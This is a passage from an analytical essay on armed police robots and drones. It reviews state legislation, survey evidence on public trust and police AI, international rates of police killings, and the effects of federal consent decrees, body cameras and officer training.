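|---|---|---|---|---|
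| North Dakota, 2015 | Yes | Drones | No | Passed |
| San Francisco, 2022 | Yes | Ground robots | No | In force |
| California, 2024 | Yes | Both | Yes | Vetoed |
| Massachusetts, 2026 | Yes, with exceptions | Both | Yes | Passed the House |
| Illinois SB 3930 | No, only private operators | Drones | Yes | Proposed |

The main dispute has been over less-lethal weapons. Crowe (2015) recounts in *Why Do Cops Need Weaponized Drones?* that North Dakota's bill originally banned all weapons on police drones, but lobbyists got it narrowed to lethal ones. The change made North Dakota the first state to legalise armed police drones. Police Magazine reported that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed his state's ban partly because police use robots to drive armed suspects out of buildings with less-lethal force.

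His example is reasonable, since the suspect in the Albuquerque motel surrendered after such an attack. EFF answers that police would not limit the weapons to emergencies, and that Tasers had already killed more than 500 people since 2010. A legislature could allow chemical irritants only against armed people who have barricaded themselves in, but it would have to rely on police to respect the condition.

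The Massachusetts bill comes closest to EFF's standard. The House passed it by 155 votes to one in May 2026, and in July the law firm Mintz (2026) reported that it was before a Senate committee. The bill, *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (Massachusetts House of Representatives, 2026), would impose at least 18 months' imprisonment on anyone who knowingly owns or operates an armed robot or drone, except the military and a few other exempt groups. It would also let individuals sue over violations and require police to file quarterly reports on every use of an armed robot.

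Under the bill, police could still use armed robots to dispose of explosives, or to destroy property when somebody faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury. The second exception could be dangerous, because a Massachusetts force might describe an attack like the one in Maine in 2018, when police blew up a mentally ill man's home, as the destruction of property. The exception would also let police own armed robots, which EFF opposes. The bill covers machines "equipped or mounted with a weapon", so lawyers could argue about whether it applies to a drone that carries nothing and rams people.

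A New York bill, S3049, is stricter. It would prohibit police from using armed robots, unarmed robots that might injure someone, and robots for surveillance, but it has been in committee since January 2026, according to Legilist's *S 3049*. Another New York proposal would ban civilians from arming robots but exempt police, according to Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots*. Bloomberg Government's *Killer Robots Targeted in Statehouses From Boston to Sacramento* (2024) reported that robot makers championed the bans in California and Massachusetts in 2024 because they worried about amateurs who post videos of home-made armed robots. That concern is separate from police violence, and a ban covering only amateurs would address it.

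### Are rules only as good as the people who apply them?

Critics can object that a police force nobody can trust will not obey its rules either. San Francisco offers some support for this. In 2022 a campaigner, John Lindsay-Poland, said the police had left 375 assault rifles out of their equipment policy. The yearly report that AB 481 requires did not appear in 2023, according to a supervisor quoted by 48 Hills (2024). Lipton and Hussain (2026), in *EFF to San Francisco Police*, say the department has expanded its use of drones beyond its written policy and avoided state and local oversight since 2024.

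Yet there is no public record of San Francisco's police killing anyone with a robot since the ban. This is weak evidence that the ban works, because they had little occasion to do so and had never done it before the ban. But concealing a death would be much harder than leaving out a report. Outsiders can also more easily check whether a police force owns an armed drone than whether an operator had no alternative to firing it. The objection is therefore stronger against detailed conditions on using a weapon than against a ban on having it.

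Even a simple limit could reduce wrongful killings by a bad police force. Force B, in the earlier example, flew its drone 400 times a year and wrongly killed almost 66 people. If a law capped it at 20 flights and the force obeyed, it would wrongly kill about three, although its officers would be no better than before. If it secretly flew half of the 380 flights it was supposed to give up, it would wrongly kill about 34. The cap would still save lives, but its value would depend heavily on whether anyone could detect the secret flights.

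The public can also choose to weaken the rules. In March 2024 San Francisco's voters approved a measure that lets police use new technology without the approval of the Board of Supervisors, 48 Hills reported. Voters may do this for good reasons, but many of them will never live where police fly drones most. A majority can authorise a risk that falls mainly on a minority, so the view has to include some rights that a vote cannot remove.

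Finally, somebody has to enforce the rules, so people who do not trust the police must rely on councils, courts, journalists and one another. This can still be safer than relying on the police alone. If three independent checks each caught half of all violations, only one in eight would escape all three. But checks that all depend on the same information are not independent. In June 2026, San Francisco's supervisors approved continued use of the equipment based on a report the police had written. The police had held two community meetings about it and received no public feedback at either, according to the San Francisco Police Department's *AB481 Annual Report 2025* (2026).

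## Whether public trust shows that police are trustworthy

When San Francisco's supervisors first voted to let police use lethal robots in 2022, the police chief took the vote as a sign of the city's confidence in his officers. A police force could make the same argument with a survey. If seven in ten residents trust their police, it may seem odd for anyone else to say that the force can't be trusted with an armed drone.

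Such a survey can help show what risk is acceptable, rather than accepted, only if people's trust depends on how the police behave. Several studies have found that trusting people are more willing to accept police technology, but there is much less evidence that better policing produces more trust.

### Who supports new police technology?

Bradford, Yesberg and colleagues (2020), in *Live facial recognition*, analysed a survey of 1,092 Londoners about police use of this technology. Just under 60% found it acceptable, according to LSE's *Support for increased police powers depends on public trust* (2020). Privacy concerns were the main influence on whether people accepted the technology, but those who considered the police trustworthy and legitimate seemed less troubled by them.

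Yesberg, Jackson and Bradford write that people's opinions of the police predicted their acceptance of the technology much better than their concern about crime did. They explain that people who see the police as legitimate let the police decide what is appropriate. If so, their approval provides little independent information about the technology, because they have left the judgement to the force that wants to use it.

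*Predictors of public support for AI in policing* (Guler, Kula and Boke, 2026) reports a similar result from a survey of 583 people in three northeastern US states. Respondents with more confidence in law enforcement were more likely to support police use of AI, as were those who knew more about AI or favoured police funding. Neither survey can establish that trust causes support, since some people may like both the police and new technology.

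In *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*, Schiff, Schiff and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 4,198 Americans. They registered their hypotheses in advance and gave each person one of eight short descriptions of a police AI tool, chosen at random. The descriptions varied in whether the local sheriff or the FBI would use the tool, whether it would predict crime or look for misconduct by officers, and whether the agency admitted that it lacked the resources and expertise to use the tool fully.

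People trusted the sheriff more than the FBI to use the tool responsibly, by 0.27 points on a five-point scale, or 0.24 standard deviations. They were also somewhat more willing to pay taxes for the sheriff's tool and to share their data with it. But support for the plan itself was only 0.07 points higher for the sheriff, a difference that could be due to chance. Average support was slightly below neutral for both agencies.

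The agency's admission that it lacked expertise made no detectable difference to trust. In the FBI version it lowered trust by 0.02 points, and the margin of error makes a fall of more than about 0.14 unlikely. Competence is part of trustworthiness, so the admission should have lowered trust. But the test was mild, because the admission was a single sentence that also said the agency hoped to have what it needed in future. Some respondents may also have taken the admission as a sign of honesty.

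Warmth towards the police did not reliably go with support for their technology either. Democrats in the experiment felt about 16 points cooler towards the police than Republicans did, on a 100-point scale, but they supported both AI tools more. *Who Trusts the Algorithm?*, a conference paper from August 2026, found the opposite pattern among 952 people online, with conservatives more supportive of all 13 police technologies it covered. The samples and tools differed, and Schiff and colleagues had finished their fieldwork in January 2022. If support can vary this much with the sample, the tool or the political climate, it is a poor guide to whether the police deserve it.

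People also distinguish between uses of the same tool. In *Public attitudes towards the use of automatic facial recognition technology*, respondents largely agreed that police should use the technology to find offenders and missing people, but not to track citizens or automate police work.

### The nearest evidence on lethal machines

None of these studies asked about weapons. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, asked 9,000 people in nine countries how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, ranging from analysing satellite images to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. The defence system had the least support in every country, but its average rating fell below the middle of the seven-point scale only in the United Kingdom (3.89).

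The belief that AI benefits society was the strongest predictor of overall support for the six uses (standardised coefficient 0.63). Opposition in principle to machines making life-and-death decisions was almost unrelated to overall support (−0.02) but predicted lower support for the autonomous system (−0.17). So people who share Heyns's objection seem to apply it to the machines he was worried about without rejecting military AI in general.

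The survey asked people how far they trusted China, Russia and the United States to behave responsibly in the world, so Chinese and American respondents rated their own country as well as the other two. This was the closest it came to asking whether people trusted their own armed forces. Among Americans, each extra point of trust in the United States was associated with only 0.06 points more support for military AI. Among Chinese respondents, trust in China had no clear relationship with support.

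Trust in the institution may therefore matter less for weapons than for cameras. But trusting a country to behave responsibly towards enemy units on a battlefield abroad is different from trusting the police at home with a suspect in a flat, so it is unclear whether the London result holds for armed police drones.

### Tyler's model and its critics

Researchers have long disputed Tom Tyler's work on whether trust depends on police conduct. In his process-based model, people come to see the police as legitimate when officers treat them fairly, and they then obey the law and cooperate more. Tyler argues that fair treatment shows people they are valued members of the community, which matters more to them than whether an encounter goes their way. *Procedural Justice in Policing* lists studies with similar results from Australia, China, England, Israel, Slovenia and South Korea.

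Much of this evidence is correlational. Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, argue that nobody has shown that making the police fairer leads people to see them as more legitimate and so to obey the law more. More fundamentally, they object that people form their opinions of the police over a lifetime, influenced by history, culture, family and neighbourhood, so a few encounters with officers may change little.

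An invented example shows how the correlation could mislead. Suppose officers treat 200 drivers identically. Half the drivers already trusted the police, and 80 of those 100 call the stop fair. Of the 100 who distrusted the police, only 40 call it fair. A later survey would find that two-thirds of the drivers who felt fairly treated trust the police, compared with a quarter of the others, even though the officers treated everyone alike. *Turning the corner on procedural justice theory* (Trinkner et al., 2019) calls this possibility reverse causality, because legitimacy influences how fair the police seem.

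Tyler's supporters can also point to experiments. Posch, in a doctoral thesis at LSE, used a Scottish field trial and several randomised experiments with online volunteers, and concluded that procedural justice plays a central causal role. Thacher (2019), in *The Limits of Procedural Justice*, considers the experimental record mixed because some studies found modest effects and others found none.

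Training studies have not settled whether procedural justice training makes people see the police as more legitimate. *Procedural justice and forensic mental health* summarises a review of 28 studies of police training that included at least one principle of procedural justice. People who dealt with the trained officers had 75% higher odds of reporting satisfaction or confidence. Their odds of seeing the police as legitimate were 58% higher, but this estimate came from only seven evaluations and could be due to chance (p = 0.148), which does not rule out an effect.

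Researchers can also compare what officers did with what people thought they did. Worden and McLean (2017), in *Citizens' Subjective Experience and Police Action*, found that officers' unfair behaviour modestly lowered people's ratings of their fairness, while fair behaviour raised them very little. Thacher reports that researchers watched video of the encounters, and that the outcome affected trust far more than the fairness they observed. In *Mirage of Police Reform*, the book that contains this study, Worden and McLean conclude that fairer policing is unlikely to bring a matching improvement in how fair the public thinks the police are. A force with a bad history might therefore reform thoroughly and still be distrusted.

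Trust may follow conduct more closely when the differences in conduct are larger. Levi, Tyler and Sacks found considerable evidence in African survey data that people were more likely to think their government deserved deference where it was relatively effective, fair and trustworthy. But governments can differ from one another far more than a training course changes a police force.

### A trial on 120 streets

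*Reforming the police through procedural justice training* (Weisburd, Telep and colleagues, 2022) reports a large trial that measured both officers' conduct and residents' opinions. The researchers chose 40 high-crime residential street segments in each of Tucson, Houston and Cambridge, Massachusetts. They randomly assigned half of the streets to officers who had taken a 40-hour course in procedural justice. The officers on the other streets had half a day's training, mostly in how to police high-crime streets. Only 28 officers took part.

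The trial ran for nine months in each city. Observers who did not know which officers had taken the course rode along with both groups and recorded 508 interactions with the public. Interviewers also surveyed residents before and after. The table gives the difference between the two groups in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is moderate.

| What was measured | Who judged it | Difference with training | Statistically significant? |
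|---|---|---|---|
| Overall procedural justice | Observers | +0.39 | Yes |
| Disrespect by officers | Observers | −0.51 | Yes |
| Police harass or mistreat people on this street | Residents | −0.47 | Yes |
| Police use more force than necessary here | Residents | −0.34 | Yes |
| Overall procedural justice | Residents | +0.10 | No |
| Legitimacy of police on this street | Residents | −0.11 | No |
| Legitimacy of police across the city | Residents | +0.11 | No |

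The trained officers also made over 60% fewer arrests, and recorded crime on their streets was 14% lower relative to the comparison streets. Officers behaved better and residents saw less mistreatment, but residents did not regard the police as more legitimate. Weisburd and colleagues write that their findings do not support Tyler's overall model. A police force could apparently become more trustworthy without the public trusting it more, so a city that required high public trust before allowing an armed drone might refuse one to a force that had improved.

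The trial could have missed a real gain in legitimacy. The results would still fit an improvement of about a quarter of a standard deviation on the street, or nearly half of one across the city, by a rough calculation from the number of streets. The trained officers also did only about half to three-fifths of the policing on their streets, so residents still met officers who had not taken the course. In Houston, the pandemic forced interviewers to do the second survey by telephone, and only 17% of the households they tried took part.

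The finding about excessive force is less secure than the table suggests. Weisburd and colleagues used a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement. With the more usual two-sided test, the result would narrowly miss the conventional significance threshold. The finding about harassment would be significant with either test.

Even so, residents' answers reflected the change when interviewers asked about specific mistreatment on their street, but not when they asked about police legitimacy there. A city using surveys to check on its police should therefore ask about specific conduct. This would only partly work with drones, because residents can report a drone that hovers over their gardens every night but not a false alarm that an operator cancelled or a recording that the police deleted.

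### When trust reduces scrutiny

Trust may also weaken the checks that keep a police force trustworthy. In *Factors influencing public views on police as warriors or guardians*, Hill, Maguire and Brimbal (2026) asked 378 communication students about a more coercive "warrior" style of policing and a "guardian" style that puts more weight on protecting and working with the community. They varied how a policewoman described her life and career, but this had no consistent effect on the students' preferences. Students who trusted the police more were markedly more supportive of the warrior style, but trust did not significantly predict support for the guardian style.

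Hill and his co-authors warn that efforts to build trust could unintentionally increase support for coercive policing. But they studied communication students, who do not represent the public as a whole. They also did not assign trust at random, so some students may have trusted the police because they already liked tough policing.

Officers' confidence in their own authority may have a similar effect. *Attitudes Toward AI‑powered Robots in Policing* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,194 Chinese police officers about humanoid patrol robots. Officers who were more confident in their own right to authority supported the robots more, and officers in general preferred a crime-fighting robot to one for public service. Confident officers might therefore raise few doubts about a new machine, even if a city relies on them to do so.

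Researchers have sometimes treated people's willingness to give up checks on the police as a benefit of legitimacy. Thacher points to an influential 2003 study in which Jason Sunshine and Tyler asked people whether officers should be free to do "whatever they think is needed to fight crime", and whether they should be able to search homes for drugs or stolen property without a judge's permission. Sunshine and Tyler counted agreement as one of the consequences of seeing the police as legitimate. Someone who agreed with both would be a poor check on a police force that wanted an armed drone.

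Chicago shows how police can exploit this kind of deference. Garry McCarthy, who took over the city's police department in 2011, wanted officers to greet pedestrians respectfully and explain why they had stopped them, which he called "selling" the stop. Thacher reports that recorded street stops roughly tripled in McCarthy's first two years. The records were patchy, but an ACLU analysis suggested that nearly half of them gave no adequate legal reason for the stop.

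The psychologist Allan Lind, who has worked with Tyler, offers an explanation of why such selling might succeed. People care whether a decision is right but often cannot tell, so they use polite treatment as a clue. They would have even less evidence for judging an armed drone's decision. A police chief could answer every question courteously after a shooting, and residents would still not know whether the software's threshold for identifying a threat was too low.

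People who trust the police can still be critical of them. Schiff and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment in which people who had trusted the police expressed less trust after researchers mentioned number-plate readers. Thacher describes how the American agents who enforced the federal liquor tax in the late 19th century were so unpopular that neighbours warned moonshiners when agents were coming. The agents gained cooperation by pursuing only deliberate offenders, granting clemency widely and seizing less property. If police can also win trust by limiting what they do, strict limits on armed drones might produce trust as well as safety.

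### Whose trust should count?

A citywide or national average can hide large differences between groups. In the summer of 2020, soon after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, Gallup found that 56% of white Americans but only 19% of Black Americans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the police.

Trust also differs by party. In the experiment by Schiff and colleagues, Republicans trusted the sheriff 0.64 points more than the FBI, while strong Democrats trusted the sheriff slightly less than the FBI. Everyone read the same descriptions, so the gap must come from what they already believed about the two agencies. Most American sheriffs are Republicans, which may be part of the reason.

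Race made less difference to opinions of police AI than Gallup's figures might suggest. *Who Trusts the Algorithm?* found that members of racial and ethnic minorities supported facial recognition and predictive policing less, but the difference was not statistically significant after controlling for politics and other factors. That adjustment could hide a real effect, because bad experiences with the police may shape a person's politics. Schiff and colleagues found that Black respondents were relatively less supportive of predicting crime than of detecting police misconduct, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049), and they found no such difference in trust. A city would have to ask residents for their views, because it could not infer them from a neighbourhood's racial makeup.

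Suppose that 90% of a city's residents live where police drones rarely fly, and 70% of them trust the police. The other 10% live where 80% of the flights take place, and only 25% of them trust the police. Citywide trust is about 66%, which could be read as a mandate. If the city instead weighted each area's trust by its share of the flights, the figure would be 34%.

It is reasonable to give more weight to people who live under the flights, because they bear most of the risk and see more of what the police do. But they may also suffer more crime and have more to gain from a drone that arrives quickly. They might accept a dangerous machine because the city has offered them nothing better, which would be consistent with Fischhoff's point about choosing between options. Weighting the survey makes it a fairer measure of the risk people accept, but it does not show that the risk is acceptable.

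### What a trust survey can replace

Perceived legitimacy has some value whether or not the police deserve it. People who regard the police as legitimate may be more willing to report crimes and give evidence. A city that ignores widespread opposition to a weapon also has a democratic problem, even if the weapon is safe. A trust survey is a reasonable proxy for whether the public would tolerate the police having more power, at least when the technology is familiar.

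Public trust is much weaker evidence than an inspection that a police force is trustworthy. Suppose that 70% of trustworthy forces have the trust of most residents, but so do 50% of untrustworthy ones. A council that initially thinks its force is as likely to be trustworthy as not should raise its estimate that the force is trustworthy to only about 58% if a survey finds that most residents trust it. If the survey finds that most do not, the council should lower its estimate to about 38%, which is a reason to investigate but not proof of misconduct.

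Better survey questions would help show whether police are trustworthy. In *Public confidence in the police*, Bradford, Weirich and colleagues (2025) used focus groups to work out a minimum standard of policing, then asked 1,484 people in England, Scotland and Wales whether the police met it, and few thought they did. These answers are still opinions, but a council can compare them with response times or complaint records more easily than it could a general statement of trust.

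The public can also be right about the technology police use. In research for the ICO, Britain's data-protection regulator, 49% of respondents believed that facial recognition might work less well for some demographic groups. British police chiefs had found this problem in their own system for searching custody photographs. But a police force cannot learn from public suspicion how biased its software is or which setting would make it safe enough.

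Of the terms in the earlier formula for wrongful deaths, residents could probably estimate *N*, the number of times a force deploys its drone, fairly well, because they would see and hear the drone. They would know about some of the misuse that makes up *m*, mostly misuse in public. They could say almost nothing about *e*, the chance that an authorised use wrongly kills someone, because estimating it requires access to the recordings and test results.

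## How police killings vary and what accountability changes

Counts of the people police kill measure police conduct more directly than surveys of trust do. If the institution determines most of the risk that police will kill someone, forces should differ widely in how often they kill, and the differences should follow from how governments train, restrict and supervise their officers. Forces do differ enormously, but it is harder to show that supervision is the reason, because the police who kill most also tend to work where many people have guns.

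### Counts from six countries

Some countries count every killing by police and others only shootings, so small differences between the rates in this table mean little.

| Country | Period | What the count covers | Deaths | Per million people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 2025 | All killings | 6,602 | 31 |
| United States | 2025 | All killings | 1,314 | 3.8 |
| Germany | 2025 | Shootings | 17 | 0.2 |
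| England and Wales | April 2025 to March 2026 | Shootings | 4 | 0.06 |
| Japan | 2018 | All killings | 2 | 0.02 |
| Norway | 2018/2019 | All killings | 0 | 0 |

No federal law requires American police to report their use of force (Campaign Zero, *Mapping Police Violence*, 2026). The American figure comes from Campaign Zero's *U.S. Police Violence in 2025* (2026). Its researchers rely mainly on local news and warn that killings may go unrecorded where newsrooms have closed. Davis Vanguard's *Mapping Police Violence* (2026) reports another count, of 1,201 deaths. Campaign Zero's new figures exclude deaths during immigration enforcement, according to News From The States.

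Brazil's figure comes from Fórum Brasileiro de Segurança Pública's *Anuário Brasileiro de Segurança Pública* (2026), a yearbook by a research organisation. Police accounted for one in six violent deaths in the country, and 122 people died in a single two-day operation in Rio de Janeiro, according to RTP's *Polícia no Brasil mata 18 pessoas por dia* (2026). According to the yearbook, its data cannot separate lawful killings from unlawful ones. The same is true of every count in the table, so none measures wrongful deaths. In November, Perfil's *RDC* (2026) reported new rules from Brazil's National Council of Justice, which oversees the courts, intended to stop police from disguising abuses as responses to resistance.

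The German count is a chronology that the civil-liberties journal CILIP has kept since 1976. It differs from the official count, according to *Police use of firearms and tasers in Germany* (2026), and until two years ago outsiders could get the official figures only on request.

The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) investigates deaths after contact with police in England and Wales. Its *Overall findings* lists four fatal shootings, a category that covers only conventional firearms. Police Professional's *Custody suicides rise for second year, IOPC finds* reports that police had used force, including restraint, in 28 of the deaths the IOPC recorded that year. If force had caused all 28, the rate would be about 0.45 per million, seven times the figure in the table.

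The Japanese and Norwegian figures are old. The Prison Policy Initiative, an American research group, published the Japanese one in 2020. A single death in Norway would raise its rate from zero to about 0.18 per million people, but no plausible correction would close the larger gaps. About 87% of the American killings involved gunfire, so American police shot dead roughly 50 times as many people per head as police in England and Wales.

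### How much do guns explain?

Paul Hirschfield, a sociologist at Rutgers University, looked for the causes of such gaps in *Exceptionally Lethal* (2023), a review of 18 countries. He found that police killings closely tracked gun homicides, with a correlation of 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. Osse and Cano had found a correlation of 0.94 in a 2017 comparison of 11 countries on six continents.

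Without Venezuela and Brazil, the correlation among the other 16 countries in Hirschfield's data is still about 0.95, so those two extremely violent countries do not produce it by themselves. It drops to about 0.57 when the United States, Argentina and Chile are also removed.

Dividing police shootings by gun homicides gives a rough idea of how much of the variation in police shootings could be due to institutions rather than gun violence. The figures below are also Hirschfield's, mostly from 2018 to 2020, and the last column shows this ratio.

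| Country | Gun homicides per million | Fatal police shootings per million | Police shootings per 100 gun homicides |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 37.7 | 3.08 | 8 |
| Canada | 7.0 | 0.59 | 8 |
| Germany | 1.4 | 0.13 | 9 |
| England and Wales | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 |
| Chile | 21.0 | 1.12 | 5 |
| France | 5.0 | 0.14 | 3 |
| Australia | 1.5 | 0.64 | 44 |

American police shot dead more than 20 times as many people per head as German police did, but about the same number for each gun homicide. The difference per head is therefore weak evidence that better institutions lead to fewer police killings. The rate per gun homicide, in the last column, still varies widely between countries. Australia's figure comes from an unusually bad year, but even in an ordinary year it would be about 23, several times France's.

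The ratio adjusts only crudely for danger, since most gun murders happen with no police officer present. The correlation also doesn't show that gun violence causes police killings. Hirschfield notes that the countries with the most police killings share histories of slavery, colonial rule or dictatorship, which may have produced both kinds of violence.

Gun violence seems to matter more for police killings than the number of guns does. Within Europe, police killings correlate moderately with gun homicides (0.53) but not with all firearm deaths, many of which are suicides. Gun ownership may still matter in the United States, where Campaign Zero's research links higher ownership in a state to more police killings. An officer there must consider that any driver reaching into a jacket could be armed.

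The most persuasive evidence that police practice matters comes from killings of people who did not have guns. About 23% of the people American police killed had a blade or a blunt object. That is nearly 0.8 deaths per million, or about 15 times the rate of *all* fatal police shootings in England and Wales. Knives are common there too, and Hirschfield puts Britain's rate of knife homicide at about two-thirds of America's. Yet British officers, most of whom don't carry guns, rarely kill people who have knives and are rarely killed by them. American officers may have more reason to fear that someone with a knife also has a gun, but this seems unlikely to explain a fifteenfold difference.

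### Law, training and investigation

Police in the United States, Canada and Australia may use deadly force if they reasonably believe there is a grave threat. Most of the other countries in Hirschfield's review require the force to be necessary. Brazil and Venezuela have this requirement on paper but do not enforce it. These five countries all have police killing rates at least two and a half times the median. However, Argentina and Chile have stricter standards than Canada and higher rates, so a strict law does not guarantee a low rate. Venezuela is a particular warning against putting rules before trust, because its police killed about 185 people per million in 2019 under a law that allowed only necessary force.

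In Europe, longer police training is associated with fewer killings by police (a correlation of −0.66). American recruits average about 21 weeks in the classroom, while Norwegian and Finnish recruits spend at least two years at a police college. But the content of training probably matters more than its length. Venezuelan police also train for two years, and Hirschfield describes their training as preparation for combat. Until recently, British officers had only about six and a half months in the classroom, followed by supervised work.

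Some of the difference shows in what officers say they would do. Researchers gave small groups of police in several countries much the same story about suspicious young men in a parked car who later flee and crash. English, Dutch and German officers expected no violence and mostly decided against a chase, partly so they could help people hurt in the crash. New Jersey officers heard a slightly different version, in which the car might be stolen. Nearly all of them said they would pursue, and would keep running after a suspect even after seeing a handgun. Officers may not act as they say they would, but a force that seeks out confrontations will face more situations where shooting looks necessary.

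Of the claims in the institutional view, the one about independent investigation is the hardest to test by comparing countries. Hirschfield explains that punishment rates cannot settle it, because few officers are punished either where investigators protect them or where officers seldom break the rules. He contrasts Britain's independent IOPC with France, where investigators rely on police personnel. But his figures for *all* killings by police are nearly identical in the two places, at 0.29 per million, although French police shoot more people. Independent investigation may have helped keep British shootings rare, but a simpler explanation would be that most British officers carry no guns.

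Hirschfield is most confident about combinations of factors. Germany and the Nordic countries all have centralised police, enforceable rules of necessity and long training, and all have lower rates of police killings than their neighbours. He presents this as a guide for later research. There are too few countries, with too many differences between them, to separate the effects of each factor.

### Different forces in one country

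Rates of police killings can vary widely within a country, where differences in national law can't explain the variation. Campaign Zero counted seven killings by the Orlando police and 16 by the New York police in 2025, which is 22 per million residents in Orlando and 1.9 per million in New York. At Orlando's rate, New York's police would have killed about 186 people. In Brazil, where criminal law is national, state rates ranged from 3.4 to 171 per million in 2024, according to Congresso em Foco's *Violência policial teve queda em 2024*.

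These ranges are wide, though much smaller than the 250-fold gap in wrongful deaths between the two invented forces in the earlier formula. Chance also explains part of the American range. Police in Long Beach, California, killed nobody in 2025 after averaging about 3.3 deaths a year. Even if nothing had changed there, about one year in 25 would pass without a death, and a country with dozens of large cities will see several such years. Chance alone doesn't explain New York's low rate, since Hirschfield reports that its police had the lowest rate among the 37 largest American cities from 2013 to 2019. He suggests that its several layers of review, some by civilians outside the chain of command, may partly explain this. New York also has stricter gun laws than Florida, so guns could again explain some of the gap.

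In 1972 New York's police department tightened its rules on when officers could shoot and began to review every shot. The criminologist James Fyfe later found that officers fired their guns about 30% less often after the change. This is better evidence for the institutional view than a comparison between countries, because the city, its residents and most of its officers stayed the same.

Rules might also increase killings. The sheriff's office in Jacksonville, Florida, let deputies carry their own handguns from May 2025. Its deputies killed 14 people that year, an increase of more than 400%, and 12 of them died after the new rule took effect. Campaign Zero suggests that deputies more at ease with their pistols may have been quicker to use them. But the office had also been hiring, and Florida had dropped its permit requirement for carrying concealed guns in 2023, so the handgun rule may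 have contributed little to the increase.

### When the federal government steps in

Since 1994 the US Department of Justice has been able to investigate a police force for a "pattern or practice" of violating people's rights. Some investigations end in a *consent decree*, a reform plan that a judge enforces, usually with an independent monitor who reports on progress. The decrees come close to a test of accountability because the city and most of its officers stay the same.

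In *Going Local* (2020), Li Sian Goh found that investigations alone made no detectable difference to police killings, but departments whose decrees came with court-appointed monitoring had about 29% fewer. Powell, Meitl and Worrall estimated in 2017 that in 23 places with decrees, civil-rights lawsuit filings fell by between 23% and 36%. Neither study could assign decrees at random. The government picks departments in crisis, and some might have improved anyway as the crisis passed. Lawsuits are also an indirect measure, because residents may sue less often once they think a judge is already dealing with the problem.

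A single city usually has too few police killings to test an effect of this size. Detecting a 29% fall reliably would require roughly 160 deaths before the decree and an equally long period after it. A department that killed seven people a year would take more than 20 years to reach 160 deaths. Averages over many departments can also hide failures. Albuquerque agreed to federal reform in 2014, after the Justice Department found that most of the fatal police shootings it had reviewed there were unjustified. A judge ended the decree in May 2025 because the city had complied. Yet Albuquerque's police killed 12 people that year, giving the department the second-highest rate of any large local force on Campaign Zero's list. The killings may all have been lawful, and New Mexico is a violent state, but compliance with the decree did not bring the rate down to an ordinary level.

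Scrutiny can also do harm. In a 2020 working paper, the economists Tanaya Devi and Roland Fryer found that crime fell slightly after most federal investigations of police departments. The exceptions were five investigations that followed a notorious death at the hands of police, in Baltimore, Chicago, Cincinnati, Ferguson and Riverside. Devi and Fryer estimated almost 900 additional homicides in these places over two years. They thought the most likely reason was that officers had abruptly stopped doing much of their work. In Chicago, contacts between police and civilians fell by almost 90% in the month after the investigation was announced.

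The effect of the investigation is hard to separate from that of the death and the protests, and the finding comes from only five places. It still matters for the formula for wrongful deaths, which counts only the people police kill. A force that responds to scrutiny by withdrawing will look safer on that measure even though more residents are killed by other people.

American cities now face much less federal scrutiny of their police. In April 2025 President Trump ordered a review of existing consent decrees. A month later the Justice Department dropped its cases against Minneapolis and Louisville, which had agreed to decrees that judges had not yet approved. It also closed investigations of six other forces and withdrew its findings against them. Later that year judges released Seattle and New Orleans from their decrees because the police had met the terms. States can still act, and Minneapolis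 remained bound by an agreement with Minnesota's human rights department. A city that wants to rely on outside supervision of an armed drone therefore has to ask who will provide it and for how long.

Police killings in the United States fell by 5% in 2025, from 1,383 to 1,314. Campaign Zero credits activists for the fall, but chance alone could produce a drop of 69 deaths from one year to the next. Campaign Zero also reports that the share of killings that lead to criminal charges has risen from about 2% to about 4%.

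### What cameras changed

In a 2019 study, David Yokum and colleagues tested whether body cameras improve police behavior. They randomly chose which of 2,224 officers in Washington, D.C., would wear cameras, then compared uses of force, complaints and court outcomes. The differences between the two groups were very small and not statistically significant.

The trial may have underestimated the effect cameras can have. Officers without cameras often worked beside officers who had them, so both groups may have behaved as though someone was recording. Washington's police had also gone through a federal reform programme in the 2000s, so they had less room to improve than a more violent force would.

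Cameras seem to have made more difference in São Paulo, whose military police kill far more often. The state's cameras recorded automatically throughout each shift. Joana Monteiro and colleagues at the Fundação Getulio Vargas, a Brazilian research institute, compared units with and without the cameras and estimated in 2022 that the cameras reduced killings by 57%. The study was not a randomised trial, and the state was introducing other controls in the same period. Cynthia Lum and colleagues reviewed 30 camera studies in 2020 and found no consistent effect on police use of force, but some sign that cameras reduce it when officers have little say over when to record.

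A body camera collects evidence, but someone still has to review it and act on it. Congresso em Foco reports that killings by police rose again in São Paulo in 2024 while they fell in Brazil as a whole. The rise came even though many São Paulo officers still wore cameras.

### What training changed

Procedural justice training improved officers' conduct in the trial on 120 streets, and it once seemed to reduce the use of force across a whole city. Chicago trained 8,480 officers in successive groups between 2012 and 2016. George Wood, Tom Tyler and Andrew Papachristos compared officers who had taken the course with those still waiting for it, and reported in 2020 that training reduced complaints by 10% and uses of force by 6.4% over two years.

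The result did not hold up well. The same researchers, working with the econometricians Jonathan Roth and Pedro Sant'Anna, found a statistical problem that had inflated the estimates. When they reanalyzed the data, they found no significant effect on complaints and only borderline evidence of an effect on force. The training might still have helped a little, since the revised estimates were consistent with both a useful reduction and almost none. The researchers deserve credit for publishing the correction, but cities had already been citing the first version.

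A different kind of course looked more promising in a newer Chicago experiment. In *A Cognitive View of Policing* (2025), Oeindrila Dube, Sandy Jo MacArthur and Anuj Shah randomly assigned 2,070 officers to normal duties or to training that taught them to consider several explanations for a person's behavior before settling on one. Trained officers used non-lethal force about 23% less often in the following months, made fewer discretionary arrests and were less likely to get hurt. Deaths were too rare for the experiment to show whether the training prevented any.

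The course addressed the "scenario fulfilment" that Arkin hoped robots would avoid. A police force can apparently reduce it in human officers, so a machine would have to beat a higher standard.

### Which findings would carry over to machines

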